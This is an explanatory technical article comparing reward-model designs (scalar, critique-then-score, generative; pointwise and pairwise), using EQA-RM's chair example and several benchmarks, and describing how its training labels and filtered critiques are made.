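# Reward models that write critiques: how to train them and how detailed to make their evaluations

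## What a reward model is and what kinds of feedback it can give

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates another model's output. Developers use one when no simple rule separates good outputs from bad. A short program can check the answer to a multiplication, but nobody has one that checks whether a summary is helpful or whether a robot described a kitchen correctly.

Developers can use the ratings both to train a model and to choose among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number for each output and shifts towards outputs that earned higher numbers. In a video game, the environment supplies these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as taking over this role, which gives developers control of the reward because they learn it from human preferences. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues,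 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Then they train the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour drifts from where it started.

A reward model can choose among another model's outputs without training that model further. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) describes best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N candidate solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the final answer. A reward model that scores fluent but wrong solutions above correct ones will pick them even when many other candidates are correct.

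### One number per output

The older design, the scalar reward model, returns a single number and no text. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. People find it easier to compare two responses than to put a number on one, so the training data consist of comparisons, and the developer needs a rule that links comparisons to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

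$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second.

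The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A Bradley–Terry score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Mahan and colleagues note that some earlier work subtracted the score of a fixed reference response to give the scores a zero point.

Other scalar models do have a fixed scale. The verifiers that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline learn from correct and incorrect solutions and return a probability of correctness between 0 and 1, but no reasons. In one of their examples, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of two other services, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The proposed solution prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, yet the scalar verifier gave it 0.999. A developer can't tell from that score that the verifier failed to account for the word "each".

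### A critique of an answer about chairs

A generative reward model writes its evaluation as text, and the developer extracts the score or preference from it. *EQA-RM* (Chen, Tan and Chen, 2025) introduces one for embodied question answering.

*Embodied Question Answering* (2017) introduced the task in a simulated house, where an agent starts at a random spot, receives a question, and must explore through a first-person camera to answer it. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) broadened the task to any agent that must understand a place well enough to answer questions about it. For example, a mobile robot might search the pantry for canned tomatoes, or smart glasses might use recorded footage to answer when the wearer asks where the keys are. EQA-RM's benchmark builds on OpenEQA's dataset of 1,636 human-written questions about real homes, offices and other interiors.

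An *episode* is the sequence of video frames that a question is about. The *reasoning trace* is the written steps that lead from what the frames show to a conclusion, and the *answer* is the short reply at the end. In Chen and colleagues' data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the traces and answers from recorded footage, and no agent moved through a building to produce them. EQA-RM therefore rates an account of looking around, which is narrower than rating a robot's movements.

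In one episode, the question is whether the chairs are tucked into the table. The trace starts with the chair nearest the camera, which stands out from a white desk, then continues across the room and ends with the conclusion that every chair is pulled out. The answer given is therefore no, but the correct answer in the dataset is yes.

EQA-RM receives the question, the trace, the answer and five frames from the video, without the correct answer. Its output format has two parts: a critique between a pair of tags, then a score between another pair. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used to produce its training examples asks for a score from 1 to 10, with 60% of the weight on the answer and 40% on the reasoning. (The format is looser in practice. In another printed example, about a black backpack, EQA-RM wrote a paragraph before the critique and another after the score. A program that extracts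 only the tagged parts can ignore both.)

For the chairs, EQA-RM gave a score of 5. The benchmark's reference score, which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned with access to the correct answer, is 4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model prompted to judge the same material, gave 9. The table shows what a developer could learn from EQA-RM's score and from its critique.

| What the developer wants to know | From the score of 5 | From the critique |
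|---|---|---|
| How good was the performance overall? | Middling | Reasonable, with a misleading answer |
| Was the answer right? | Unclear | No |
| Where is the evidence? | No information | At the wooden desks in the later frames, where the chairs are partly tucked in |
| Did the agent find the relevant objects? | No information | Yes, in the initial frames |
| Was the reasoning at fault? | Unclear | No, the reasoning was sound |
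| Can a training program use it directly? | Yes | No, someone or something must first turn the text into a number |

The "unclear" entries follow from the weighting. An agent that gets 5 out of 10 for both its answer and its reasoning scores 5 overall, and so does one that gets 2 for its answer and 9.5 for its reasoning. A developer would repair the agent differently in each case, but can't tell from the score which case applies.

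The critique is also flawed. The trace got a visual fact wrong when it placed every chair away from the desks. If some chairs were tucked in, the trace misdescribed the room, yet EQA-RM's critique praises the agent's visual grounding and says the reasoning was sound. A reader can spot this contradiction in the written critique, but would have missed it if the only feedback were a score of 5. This is a single example that the researchers chose for their paper's opening figure, so it illustrates the format but is poor evidence of typical quality.

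The critique is also of little use as advice. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes critic models, whose purpose is the critique itself, from generative reward models, whose critiques are mainly a by-product of the score. EQA-RM's critique about the chairs fits the second description. It identifies the wrong answer and where to look, but includes no instructions that would help an agent do better, such as checking every desk before generalising.

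### Checking words against pictures

EQA-RM is a multimodal reward model, meaning that its input includes images or video as well as text. *MSRL* (2026) broadly divides the work of such models into judging text about visual material and judging images or videos that another model has generated. Both tasks require the judge to check claims against the visual material. A text-only judge can assess much of an argument's quality by checking whether it is coherent, but a multimodal judge needs more than that, because a trace can be coherent and still misdescribe the room.

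GPT-4o's evaluation of the chairs is an example of this trap. Its critique praised the response's structure, its logic, and the agreement between the trace and the answer. Those judgments are defensible, but anyone could make them without watching the video. The critique also wrongly described the visual grounding as accurate, and this was the only point that required looking at the frames.

The same difficulty arises with generated images. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) compares two images generated for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which shows the correct arrangement. When asked for an overall quality score, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gave both images 0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper presents this as a reason to ask the judge specific questions, such as whether the tree partly hides the bench. One pair of images cannot show how often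 overall scores fail this way, but it does show that a judge can receive an image and still give a score that doesn't reflect the detail in question.

Video adds the problem of missing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its traces from whole episodes, while EQA-RM works from five selected frames. An object that the trace describes correctly may appear in none of them. Chen and colleagues warned the model that produced the reference scores about this. A judge that sees only selected frames can tell that they don't support a claim but may not be able to tell whether the claim is false.

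### Scoring one output or comparing several

A developer has to decide whether a reward model gives a number or a text, and also how many responses it considers at once. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate decisions. *Pointwise* scoring gives each response its own score, while *pairwise* scoring picks the better of two. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives a typical sentence for each: "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" and "Response 1 is better than Response 2".

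A scalar Bradley–Terry model is trained on pairs of responses, but it is a pointwise judge because, once trained, it scores one response at a time. EQA-RM is also pointwise. It gave the answer about the chairs a 5 without comparing it to any other answer. Generative models can also be pairwise. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a set of human-annotated response pairs to compare judges that all write a critique and then choose A or B. The comparison includes how well the critiques recover the points that people raised.

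*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing 32 answers with one another takes 496 judgements, against 32 pointwise scores. Pairwise comparison also needs at least two answers, and the chairs example has only one. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two good answers, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

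### From prompted judges to trained ones

In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues named the practice of asking a strong language model to grade or compare chatbot answers "LLM-as-a-judge". They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and counted the explanations that came with the verdicts as one of the method's two main benefits. Other researchers were already training models to write critiques that year. One of these models, Auto-J, could score a single response or compare two, and *Sailing by the Stars* lists it among generative reward models. Three papers in 2024 developed trained judges further, and they differ in how they produce the score. In August Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to write out a check of a mathematical solution and then answer whether it was correct. The score was the probability of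 the word "Yes", averaged over several written checks. On the cable problem, the verifier identified the mispriced bundle in its written check, and the score fell to 0.0015. The same month, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the numerical output layer of a scalar model but had the model write a critique first, so the layer computed the score from the prompt, the response and the critique together. Liu and colleagues later called this arrangement "semi-scalar". In October Mahan and colleagues trained a pairwise judge that reasons in writing and then names the better of two answers, using human preferences to separate its successful reasoning from its failures. A year later, EQA-RM applied the written judge to video and took the score directly from the text.

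### The two claims made for EQA-RM

Chen and colleagues claim that their training method teaches the judge to understand what it evaluates. They had noticed that supervised training on sample evaluations tended to teach the format of a good critique without much understanding of the episode. They therefore use contrastive group-relative policy optimisation, or C-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the judge's accuracy on intact inputs with its accuracy on damaged ones, such as shuffled frames. They say this forces the judge to take in the order of events, spatial detail and the logic of the trace. Testing this claim requires comparing C-GRPO with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same few hundred examples, which might have done as well.

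The EQA-RM paper also claims that users can adjust how detailed the model's evaluations are, from a concise score to a full critique of reasoning and grounding, without retraining it. Its main result is that accuracy on its own benchmark rises from 42.47% to 61.86% when the model evaluates each answer 32 times and combines the scores. The gain is large, but it comes from repeating the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether users can get a more detailed evaluation or only a more reliable score.

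## Choosing between a bare score, a critique and a comparison

Evaluating an answer 32 times helps EQA-RM only because its evaluations differ. Many reward models return the same result every time, so repeating their evaluations can't improve the judgement. Liu and colleagues, of the AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, compared reward model designs on whether their results vary and on how many answers they can rate at once.

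Reward models can be scalar, semi-scalar or generative. A scalar model gives the same number every time it is run. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and uses it to compute the number. The critique differs from run to run, but the number barely changes. Averaging eight runs raised one such model's benchmark score by only 0.3 points. A generative model writes its score as part of its text, so a critique that identifies a different fault can end in a different score.

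How many outputs a model can rate depends on whether it works pointwise or pairwise.

| Design | Example | Can repeated sampling change the reward? | How many outputs can it rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pointwise | Bradley–Terry model | No | One at a time, so any number |
| Scalar, pairwise | PairRM | No | Two |
| Critique, then a scalar head | Critique-out-Loud | Slightly | One at a time, so any number |
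| Critique only, pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge | Yes | Two |
| Critique only, pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM | Yes | One, two or many in one prompt |

PairRM reads two responses and returns one number, whose sign indicates which response is better. It can't score a single response on its own. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built, reads any number of responses together and writes a score from 1 to 10 for each. It picked the most helpful of several responses about as accurately from the full list (62.3% of the time) as from pairs (62.1%).

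### One base model, three designs

Published reward models differ in size and training data as well as design, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much the design matters. Liu and colleagues therefore built all three designs on Gemma-2-27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter language model, and used the same training data wherever the design allowed. Each figure below is the percentage of cases in which the model picked the best response.

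| Design | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then a scalar head | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Critique only | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Reward Bench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference uses crowdsourced human choices, PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers, and RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

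The overall scores don't show which design is better, because they lie within 1.3 points of one another and one of them may be wrong. In the paper's detailed results, the scalar model's category scores on Reward Bench average 87.1, but the summary table gives 81.7. PairRM's category scores average 81.7, but the summary table gives 87.1. If the summary table swapped the two totals by mistake, the scalar model's overall score is 70.0, just above the generative model's 69.9.

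The gaps are much larger on particular kinds of task, and the possible mix-up doesn't affect them. On PPE Correctness, the scalar model led by 66.7 to 59.8. More than half of that lead comes from one of the five subsets, Python programming, where the scalar model scored 68.8 and the generative model scored 50.1, about the same as guessing between two responses. On harmful requests from RMB, the generative model picked the more harmless of two responses 76.1% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the scalar model. The scalar model was slightly better at picking the more helpful of two RMB responses, by 83.0% to 80.5%.

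A further experiment suggests an explanation. When Liu and colleagues gave the generative model the correct answer, its PPE Correctness score rose from 59.8 to 91.6, and its programming score to 86.6. So it could usually judge whether a response agreed with a known answer, but often couldn't work out the answer. Writing a critique seems to help when the model can already recognize what is wrong with a response, such as dangerous instructions, and writing makes it use that ability. It helps much less when finding the fault requires solving a problem the model can't solve. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may pick up hidden features of questions and responses, which would let them rank solutions without solving the problems.

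If this is right, critiques should become more useful as base models get better at reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model with built-in reasoning, to judge pairs of responses either by naming the better one in its first token (a word or part of a word) or by reasoning in writing first. Written reasoning raised its average over three benchmarks from 77.6 to 84.2. It also raised the score from 65.1 to 72.4 on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness on difficult tasks, the kind of question where DeepSeek's generative model had struggled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern with model size. Scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially by 32 billion.

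Extra training data can make up much of the difference, though. Wu and colleagues used 20,000 training examples. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with the same Qwen3-8B base, was trained on 20 million annotations and averaged 83.2 on the same three benchmarks without writing critiques. A developer with that much data may not need critiques to rank responses accurately.

### The same contest with images

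In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest multimodal equivalent of DeepSeek's comparison. They trained each design on the same set of about 200,000 preference pairs, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default base. Their "naive" model outputs only a scalar score, and their "critic-based" model writes a critique before giving a score. They also trained two generative models that compare a pair of responses. One outputs only "1" or "2", and the other, R1-Reward, reasons at length before answering.

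| Design | Multimodal RewardBench, average | Its coding category | Its safety and bias category | VL-RewardBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 64.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 | 75.6 |
| Critic-based | 63.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Generative, verdict only | 69.3 | 55.5 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Generative, long reasoning | 82.2 | 79.6 | 99.6 | 71.4 |

R1-Reward wins easily on one benchmark, and the naive model wins on the other. A verdict-only generative model, which writes no critique, scores 75.3 on safety, against 42.9 for the naive model, so much of R1-Reward's safety gain doesn't depend on written reasoning. On coding, the verdict-only model scored just 55.5, while R1-Reward scored 57.4 before reinforcement learning and 79.6 after it. Written reasoning wasn't enough for coding until training had improved it.

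The critic-based model did worst on both benchmarks. It bases its score on the critique it writes, so a poor critique can make the score less accurate. It learned from critiques written by GPT-4o. The researchers note that the original version of this design, which used human-written critiques, performed slightly better, but human critiques are hard to collect in quantity.

The results for code seem to contradict DeepSeek's, where the scalar model was the one that could judge programs. *BaseReward* offers a way to reconcile them. It suggests that the generative models' advantage on code and safety comes mainly from knowledge already in the base model, and that a scalar model might catch up if it were trained on data covering those subjects. On that view, a scalar model does well on whatever its preference data taught it, while a generative model can also draw on what its base learned earlier.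 The paper doesn't test this by adding the missing data.

They also write that the naive model matches or beats R1-Reward on visual question answering, general questions and hallucination (claims about things that aren't in the image). Their table supports this for general questions, where the naive model leads 79.8 to 64.8, and roughly for visual question answering, where it trails 84.3 to 86.5. But R1-Reward is clearly ahead on hallucination, 85.7 to 78.4. That category matters most for a judge like EQA-RM, which must notice when a trace describes something the frames don't show.

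The researchers nevertheless chose the naive design for their final model because it is simpler, takes less compute to run and is easier to use in reinforcement learning. Replacing the single layer that produces the score with a small two-layer network raised its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports a scalar model beating one that writes critiques, by 65.36% to 60.18% when the judge could declare a tie and by 73.68% to 69.71% when it couldn't. This isn't a fair test of the designs, because the scalar model was trained on 317,000 preference pairs and the critique-writing model on 10,000, and they had different base models.

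### Comparing without writing

A judge doesn't have to write in order to compare. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a scalar model that reads all the candidate responses together. They place the responses one after another behind the question and the image or video, with a separator between them. The model reads the whole sequence once. A value head, a small network on top of the language model, then turns its internal representation at the end of each response into a score. Since later responses come after earlier ones in the sequence, the model can take the earlier ones into account when it scores them. For $N$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the training loss is

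$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the response that annotators ranked highest. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry loss, and with more it still depends only on the differences between scores. Such a model can rank four answers about the chairs but can't say whether any of them deserves a 5.

Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averages 71.2 over six image and video benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Reward, 66.9 for a prompted Qwen3-VL-32B and 69.5 for GPT-5. But R1-Reward beats it by 82.2 to 73.2 on Multimodal RewardBench, and GPT-5 beats it by 87.1 to 62.5 on a new image benchmark that Yang and colleagues made, where the judge must find the best of four responses. On the matching video benchmark, their model scores highest in their main comparison, but only 50.7%,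 where guessing would give 25%.

Its results depend on its base model and training data as well as its design. The version that scored 71.2 was based on Molmo2-4B and trained on 436,000 examples. The same method applied to Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 65.1, below R1-Reward. A more controlled test kept the base model and a smaller training set fixed and changed only the scoring method. On Molmo2-4B, scoring the responses together gave 64.8, against 54.0 for scoring each one separately. On Qwen3-VL-4B the gain was only 2.1 points. At least part of the advantage of pairwise generative judges over older scalar models may therefore come from judging the responses together rather than from the text they write.

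Generative judges can be less accurate when they choose among more responses than they were trained to compare. When Yang and colleagues had R1-Reward choose directly from four responses instead of comparing them in pairs, its accuracy on their image benchmark fell from 58.8% to 40.0%.

### Text-only judges in 2026

A table in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's design alone predicts little about its benchmark scores. A scalar model, the Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averages 85.6 across three text benchmarks, while RM-R1, a reasoning model with 32 billion, averages 70.4. RM-R1 isn't typical of reasoning models, since RRM, which is the same size, averages 77.2. But scalar models vary as much, and the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B averages 78.1.

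Skill-RM comes first with 86.2. It gives a general language model, Qwen3.5-27B, a written judging procedure and a library of material, including scoring rubrics, checklists and tools that run code. The model selects what suits the case, records evidence for each criterion and then decides. The same model scores 83.9 with an ordinary judging prompt, so the procedure adds 2.3 points. Pasting the material straight into the prompt lowered the score to 81.0. Skill-RM uses a 27-billion-parameter model and consults several resources per case, but it scores only 0.6 points higher than an 8-billion-parameter model that writes nothing.

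The procedure matters much more for judging whether responses follow detailed instructions. *Skill-RM* measures this with Kendall correlation, which is 1 when the judge's ranking matches the human one, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when the order is reversed. Skill-RM reached 0.524, the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge 0.411 and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which outputs only a score, 0.133. Writing text doesn't by itself explain the higher results, because the two trained generative reward models in the comparison did worse than Skywork, with 0.072 and 0.052. The two successful judges both use a strong general-purpose model that can check a response against each stated requirement.

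### Cost per evaluation

The compute a reward model needs depends on how often it must read the input and how much it writes. Yang and colleagues count the passes that different designs need to rank $N$ responses. The table adds pointwise critiques to their counts. EQA-RM writes these for one answer at a time, while DeepSeek-GRM can write them for a whole list.

| Design | Passes for N responses | Passes for 4 | Text written |
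|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, all responses together | 1 | 1 | None |
| Scalar, one response at a time | N | 4 | None |
| Critique, then a scalar head | 2N | 8 | One critique per response |
| Critique only, in pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | One critique per pair |
| Critique only, one response at a time | N | 4 | One critique per response |
| Critique only, whole list | 1 | 1 | One critique covering the list |

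These passes don't all take the same amount of compute. A scalar model can give its score once it has read the input, but a generative model must then write its critique token by token. Wu and colleagues contrast fast judgements, which take a single token, with reasoned ones, which take hundreds. For short text inputs, writing the critique can account for much of the compute.

For video, reading the input often takes more computation than writing the critique. The video inputs that Yang and colleagues gave Molmo2-4B averaged 12,539 tokens, against 2,636 for images. A 300-token critique would make the video sequence only about 2% longer, though generating it takes time because the model produces the tokens one after another. Reading the same video four times, once for each response, adds far more computation. By having the model read it once for all four responses, Yang and colleagues cut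 computation by a factor of about 4 and waiting time by a factor of up to 3.9. For images, where the responses make up more of the input, computation fell by a factor of about 2.3.

Developers can also make fewer comparisons. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with a few fixed reference responses instead of with every other response. For 32 responses and two references, that takes 64 comparisons instead of 496. For four responses, it would take eight instead of six, so the method saves comparisons only for larger groups.

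A reward model can also write critiques only for difficult cases. The hybrid version of Wu and colleagues' model first gives a quick verdict. It then reasons in writing only if the two options have similar probabilities and it has also put too much probability on tokens other than "A" and "B". This version averaged 84.3, about the same as reasoning every time, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The saving was 39.1% on Reward Bench but only 6.2% on the harder JudgeBench, so a developer whose cases are mostly hard will save little.

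### What the builder needs to know from the judge

Written reasons are necessary when someone has to act on them, such as a developer repairing an embodied agent or a person checking the judge's decisions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the lack of written reasons as a limitation of their model.

A builder who wants to change the criteria without retraining can sometimes use a model that returns only a score. Jin and colleagues' scalar model takes a written criterion as part of its input and scores the response against it. The model needed training examples with written criteria to do this well, and without them its benchmark score fell from 65.36 to 58.67. When requirements are long and differ from case to case, the instruction-following results suggest using a capable general model to check them one by one.

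A scalar model is the natural first choice for picking the best of many candidates, especially if it can process a video they share once instead of once per candidate. It needs enough preference data on the right subjects, and the builder should test it on responses that look good but are wrong. Wu and colleagues found that scalar models did better on the easy cases of RM-Bench and generative models did better on the hard ones, where the worse response has the more appealing style. Style can still mislead a model that writes critiques, as it did when GPT-4o gave the answer about the chairs a 9.

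Reinforcement learning also needs a fast judge, because every output the model tries must be scored. Liu and colleagues say that slow evaluation hinders the large-scale use of generative reward models in reinforcement learning, although running several critiques in parallel limits the delay. Benchmark accuracy alone isn't enough to make this choice. Wang and colleagues found that a generative model's lead in ranking largely disappeared when it supplied rewards for training. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with rewards from a trained judge that gave only its answer reached a higher peak performance than one trained with a judge that reasoned first.

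For a judge that receives a single output, as EQA-RM does, the choice is usually between a pointwise score with a critique and one without. Liu and colleagues compared the two on ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in single responses. Their generative model, which writes a critique, did slightly better than the scalar model with the same base, at 72.2% against 69.3%. These figures are roughly the chance that a judge scores a correct response above a faulty one. A builder who needs both rankings and reasons can use a scalar model to rank every candidate and a generative one to write critiques only for the outputs that someone will examine.

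## Making the labels and training the model to write critiques

Training a judge to write critiques requires outputs for it to judge and trustworthy scores for those outputs. OpenEQA supplies questions, correct answers and footage, but not outputs or scores, so Chen and colleagues had to create them. They then trained EQA-RM in two stages, first on filtered examples of critiques and then by reinforcement learning on the scores it gave.

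### Scores that depend on a hidden answer

Chen and colleagues wanted a mix of right and wrong answers, so they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write several for each question. They instructed the model to answer every time, and to "confidently generate a plausible incorrect answer" if the evidence was insufficient. A judge therefore can't rely on hesitant wording to spot errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was then given the true answer and scored every answer and trace. The paper describes whole-number scores from 0 to 10, though the printed prompt gives a range of 1 to 10. The 60% for the answer depended on how closely its meaning matched the true answer, and the 40% for reasoning depended on whether the trace was logical, described the frames accurately and supported the answer. People then verified the scores, but the paper doesn't report how many they checked or changed.

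EQA-RM has to predict these scores without the true answer. The prompt used to generate its training examples calls for judging whether the answer is plausible given the frames and whether they confirm it, rather than comparing it with the true answer. This is a reasonable substitute, but the frames aren't always enough to determine the score. In the example about the black backpack, the agent answered that it was on the floor next to the chair. The dataset's answer is that it's on the floor next to the bed, and the label is 7. According to EQA-RM's critique, the backpack lay between the bed and the chair. If so, both answers are true, and even a perfect view of the room wouldn't show which piece of furniture the annotator had chosen to mention.

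Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a critique with each score. These critiques may draw on the true answer, which EQA-RM won't have when it judges, so Chen and colleagues didn't train EQA-RM on them.

### When a model writes the wrong answers

Having a model write the wrong answers is cheap, but it can pass the model's own weaknesses on to the judge. *VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in vision-language models, which often invent objects, miscount them or get their colours wrong. A judge trained on such answers may absorb the errors instead of learning to catch them. The paper notes that a stronger model would help, but that developers need good training data to build one.

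Another, simpler problem is that a weak model asked for a wrong answer sometimes gives a right one, which the judge then learns to reject.

To address this, Zhang, Miao and colleagues use an object detector, which finds objects in an image without relying on the language model's description. They list the objects that a supposedly wrong answer mentions and compare them with the detector's list. If the answer mentions something the detector didn't find, they keep the answer as a confirmed error. Otherwise, a stronger vision-language model uses the detector's list to help decide whether the answer is actually correct. If it is, they replace it with a new wrong answer, made by changing objects in the correct one.

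With Qwen-VL-7B as the base model, this check raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 61.8% to 67.3%, and on its hallucination questions from 70.1% to 78.2%. With InternVL-4B, overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, and accuracy on the hallucination questions fell slightly from 77.2%. The check may help less when the base model already handles hallucinations well.

For EQA-RM, the true answer serves part of the detector's purpose by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro outside information for 60% of the score. For the 40% based on reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to check the trace against a few frames using its own vision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may have entered the scores and, through them, both stages of training. Their benchmark wouldn't reveal this because its labels come from the same model, so a judge that had learned Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes would score higher on it.

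### The benchmark and its two measures

Chen and colleagues divided the scored answers into a training set and a benchmark, EQARewardBench. The footage comes from ScanNet and HM3D, two collections of 3D scans of indoor spaces.

| Source of footage | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 697 | 713 |
| HM3D | 0 | 823 |
| Sum | 697 | 1,536 |

The paper gives the test total as 1,546, ten more than the sum of its parts. This doesn't affect the overall results, which are unweighted averages of the ScanNet and HM3D figures. No episode appears in both the training and test data, and the HM3D items test whether EQA-RM can handle buildings from an unfamiliar collection. But the same model wrote all the answers, so neither the ScanNet nor the HM3D items test whether EQA-RM can judge another agent's mistakes.

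The benchmark has two measures. With $s_i$ as the judge's score for item $i$ and $s_i^*$ as the label, they are

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(|s_i-s_i^*|\le 2\big),\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-s_i^*)^2}$$

Accuracy is the share of scores within two points of the label. RMSE, the root mean square error, is lower for better judges and gives large errors much more weight. In the chairs example, where the label is 4, EQA-RM's score of 5 counts as accurate and adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, while GPT-4o's score of 9 counts as inaccurate and adds 25.

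Counting a score as accurate when it is within two points of the label is lenient on a ten-point scale. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would be accurate 50% of the time when the label was 5, since any score from 3 to 7 would count, and 30% of the time when the label was 10. Its overall accuracy would be between 30% and 50%, depending on how common each label is. EQA-RM's base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored 33.1%, and EQA-RM scored 42.5% when it evaluated each answer once. Both figures are within that range. The paper doesn't give the distribution of the labels or the accuracy of a judge that always returns the same score, so it's hard to tell how much skill 42.5% represents.

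RMSE gives a clearer sign of improvement over the base model, from 4.00 to 2.95. It also makes EQA-RM look far better than GPT-4o, which has an RMSE of 6.08 despite an accuracy of 58.5%. But GPT-4o's two figures for HM3D can't both be right if its scores stayed between 0 and 10. The paper puts 60.17% of them within two points of the label. If all of those were off by exactly two points and every other score was off by ten, the RMSE would be

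$$\sqrt{0.6017\times 2^2+0.3983\times 10^2}\approx 6.50$$

The paper reports 6.85. Either some of GPT-4o's scores fell outside the scale or the table has an error, so the size of EQA-RM's advantage on this measure is unreliable.

### Choosing critiques to imitate

EQA-RM's first training stage is rejection fine-tuning. An auxiliary model, which the paper doesn't name, writes $N$ evaluations of each training item without the true answer. Chen and colleagues remove those with inaccurate scores. They also remove every evaluation of an item if all $N$ were accurate, on the grounds that the item is too easy. In symbols, they keep evaluation $k$ of item $i$ if

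$$|s_i^*-s_{i,k}|<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad E_i<N$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $E_i$ is the number of accurate evaluations of that item. Suppose the auxiliary model evaluates the answer about the chairs four times, and the tolerance is 2. The label is 4.

| Four sampled scores | Accurate scores | Evaluations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8, 9 | 3 and 5 | The two that gave 3 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | All four | None, because the item is too easy |
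| 6, 7, 8, 9 | None | None |

The filter is slightly stricter than the benchmark. A score of 6, exactly two points from the label, fails the filter but would count as accurate on the benchmark.

EQA-RM then learns to reproduce the remaining critiques and scores. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each of their tokens, given the question, frames, trace and answer.

However, an evaluation may pass the filter by luck. With a tolerance of 2, a random score from 1 to 10 passes 30% of the time for most labels, and at least one of four random scores passes 76% of the time. The filter also doesn't check the critique, so one with bad reasons becomes a training example if its score is close enough to the label. This may partly explain why EQA-RM learned the format in this stage but didn't become more accurate.

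### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of filter for DeepSeek-GRM. They sampled three evaluations per item and counted an evaluation as correct if it gave the best response the highest score, with no tie. Some items were so hard that none of their sampled evaluations were correct, so the filter would have removed these items. To keep some of them, they also tried *hinted sampling*, in which they told the model which response was best and had it write another evaluation. They kept this evaluation if its scores agreed with the hint.

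The hint helped with hard items but sometimes produced critiques that took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model told that the second solution is correct can write that verdict without checking the steps. A judge trained on such critiques learns to give verdicts it can't work out without the hint. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote when shown the true answer.

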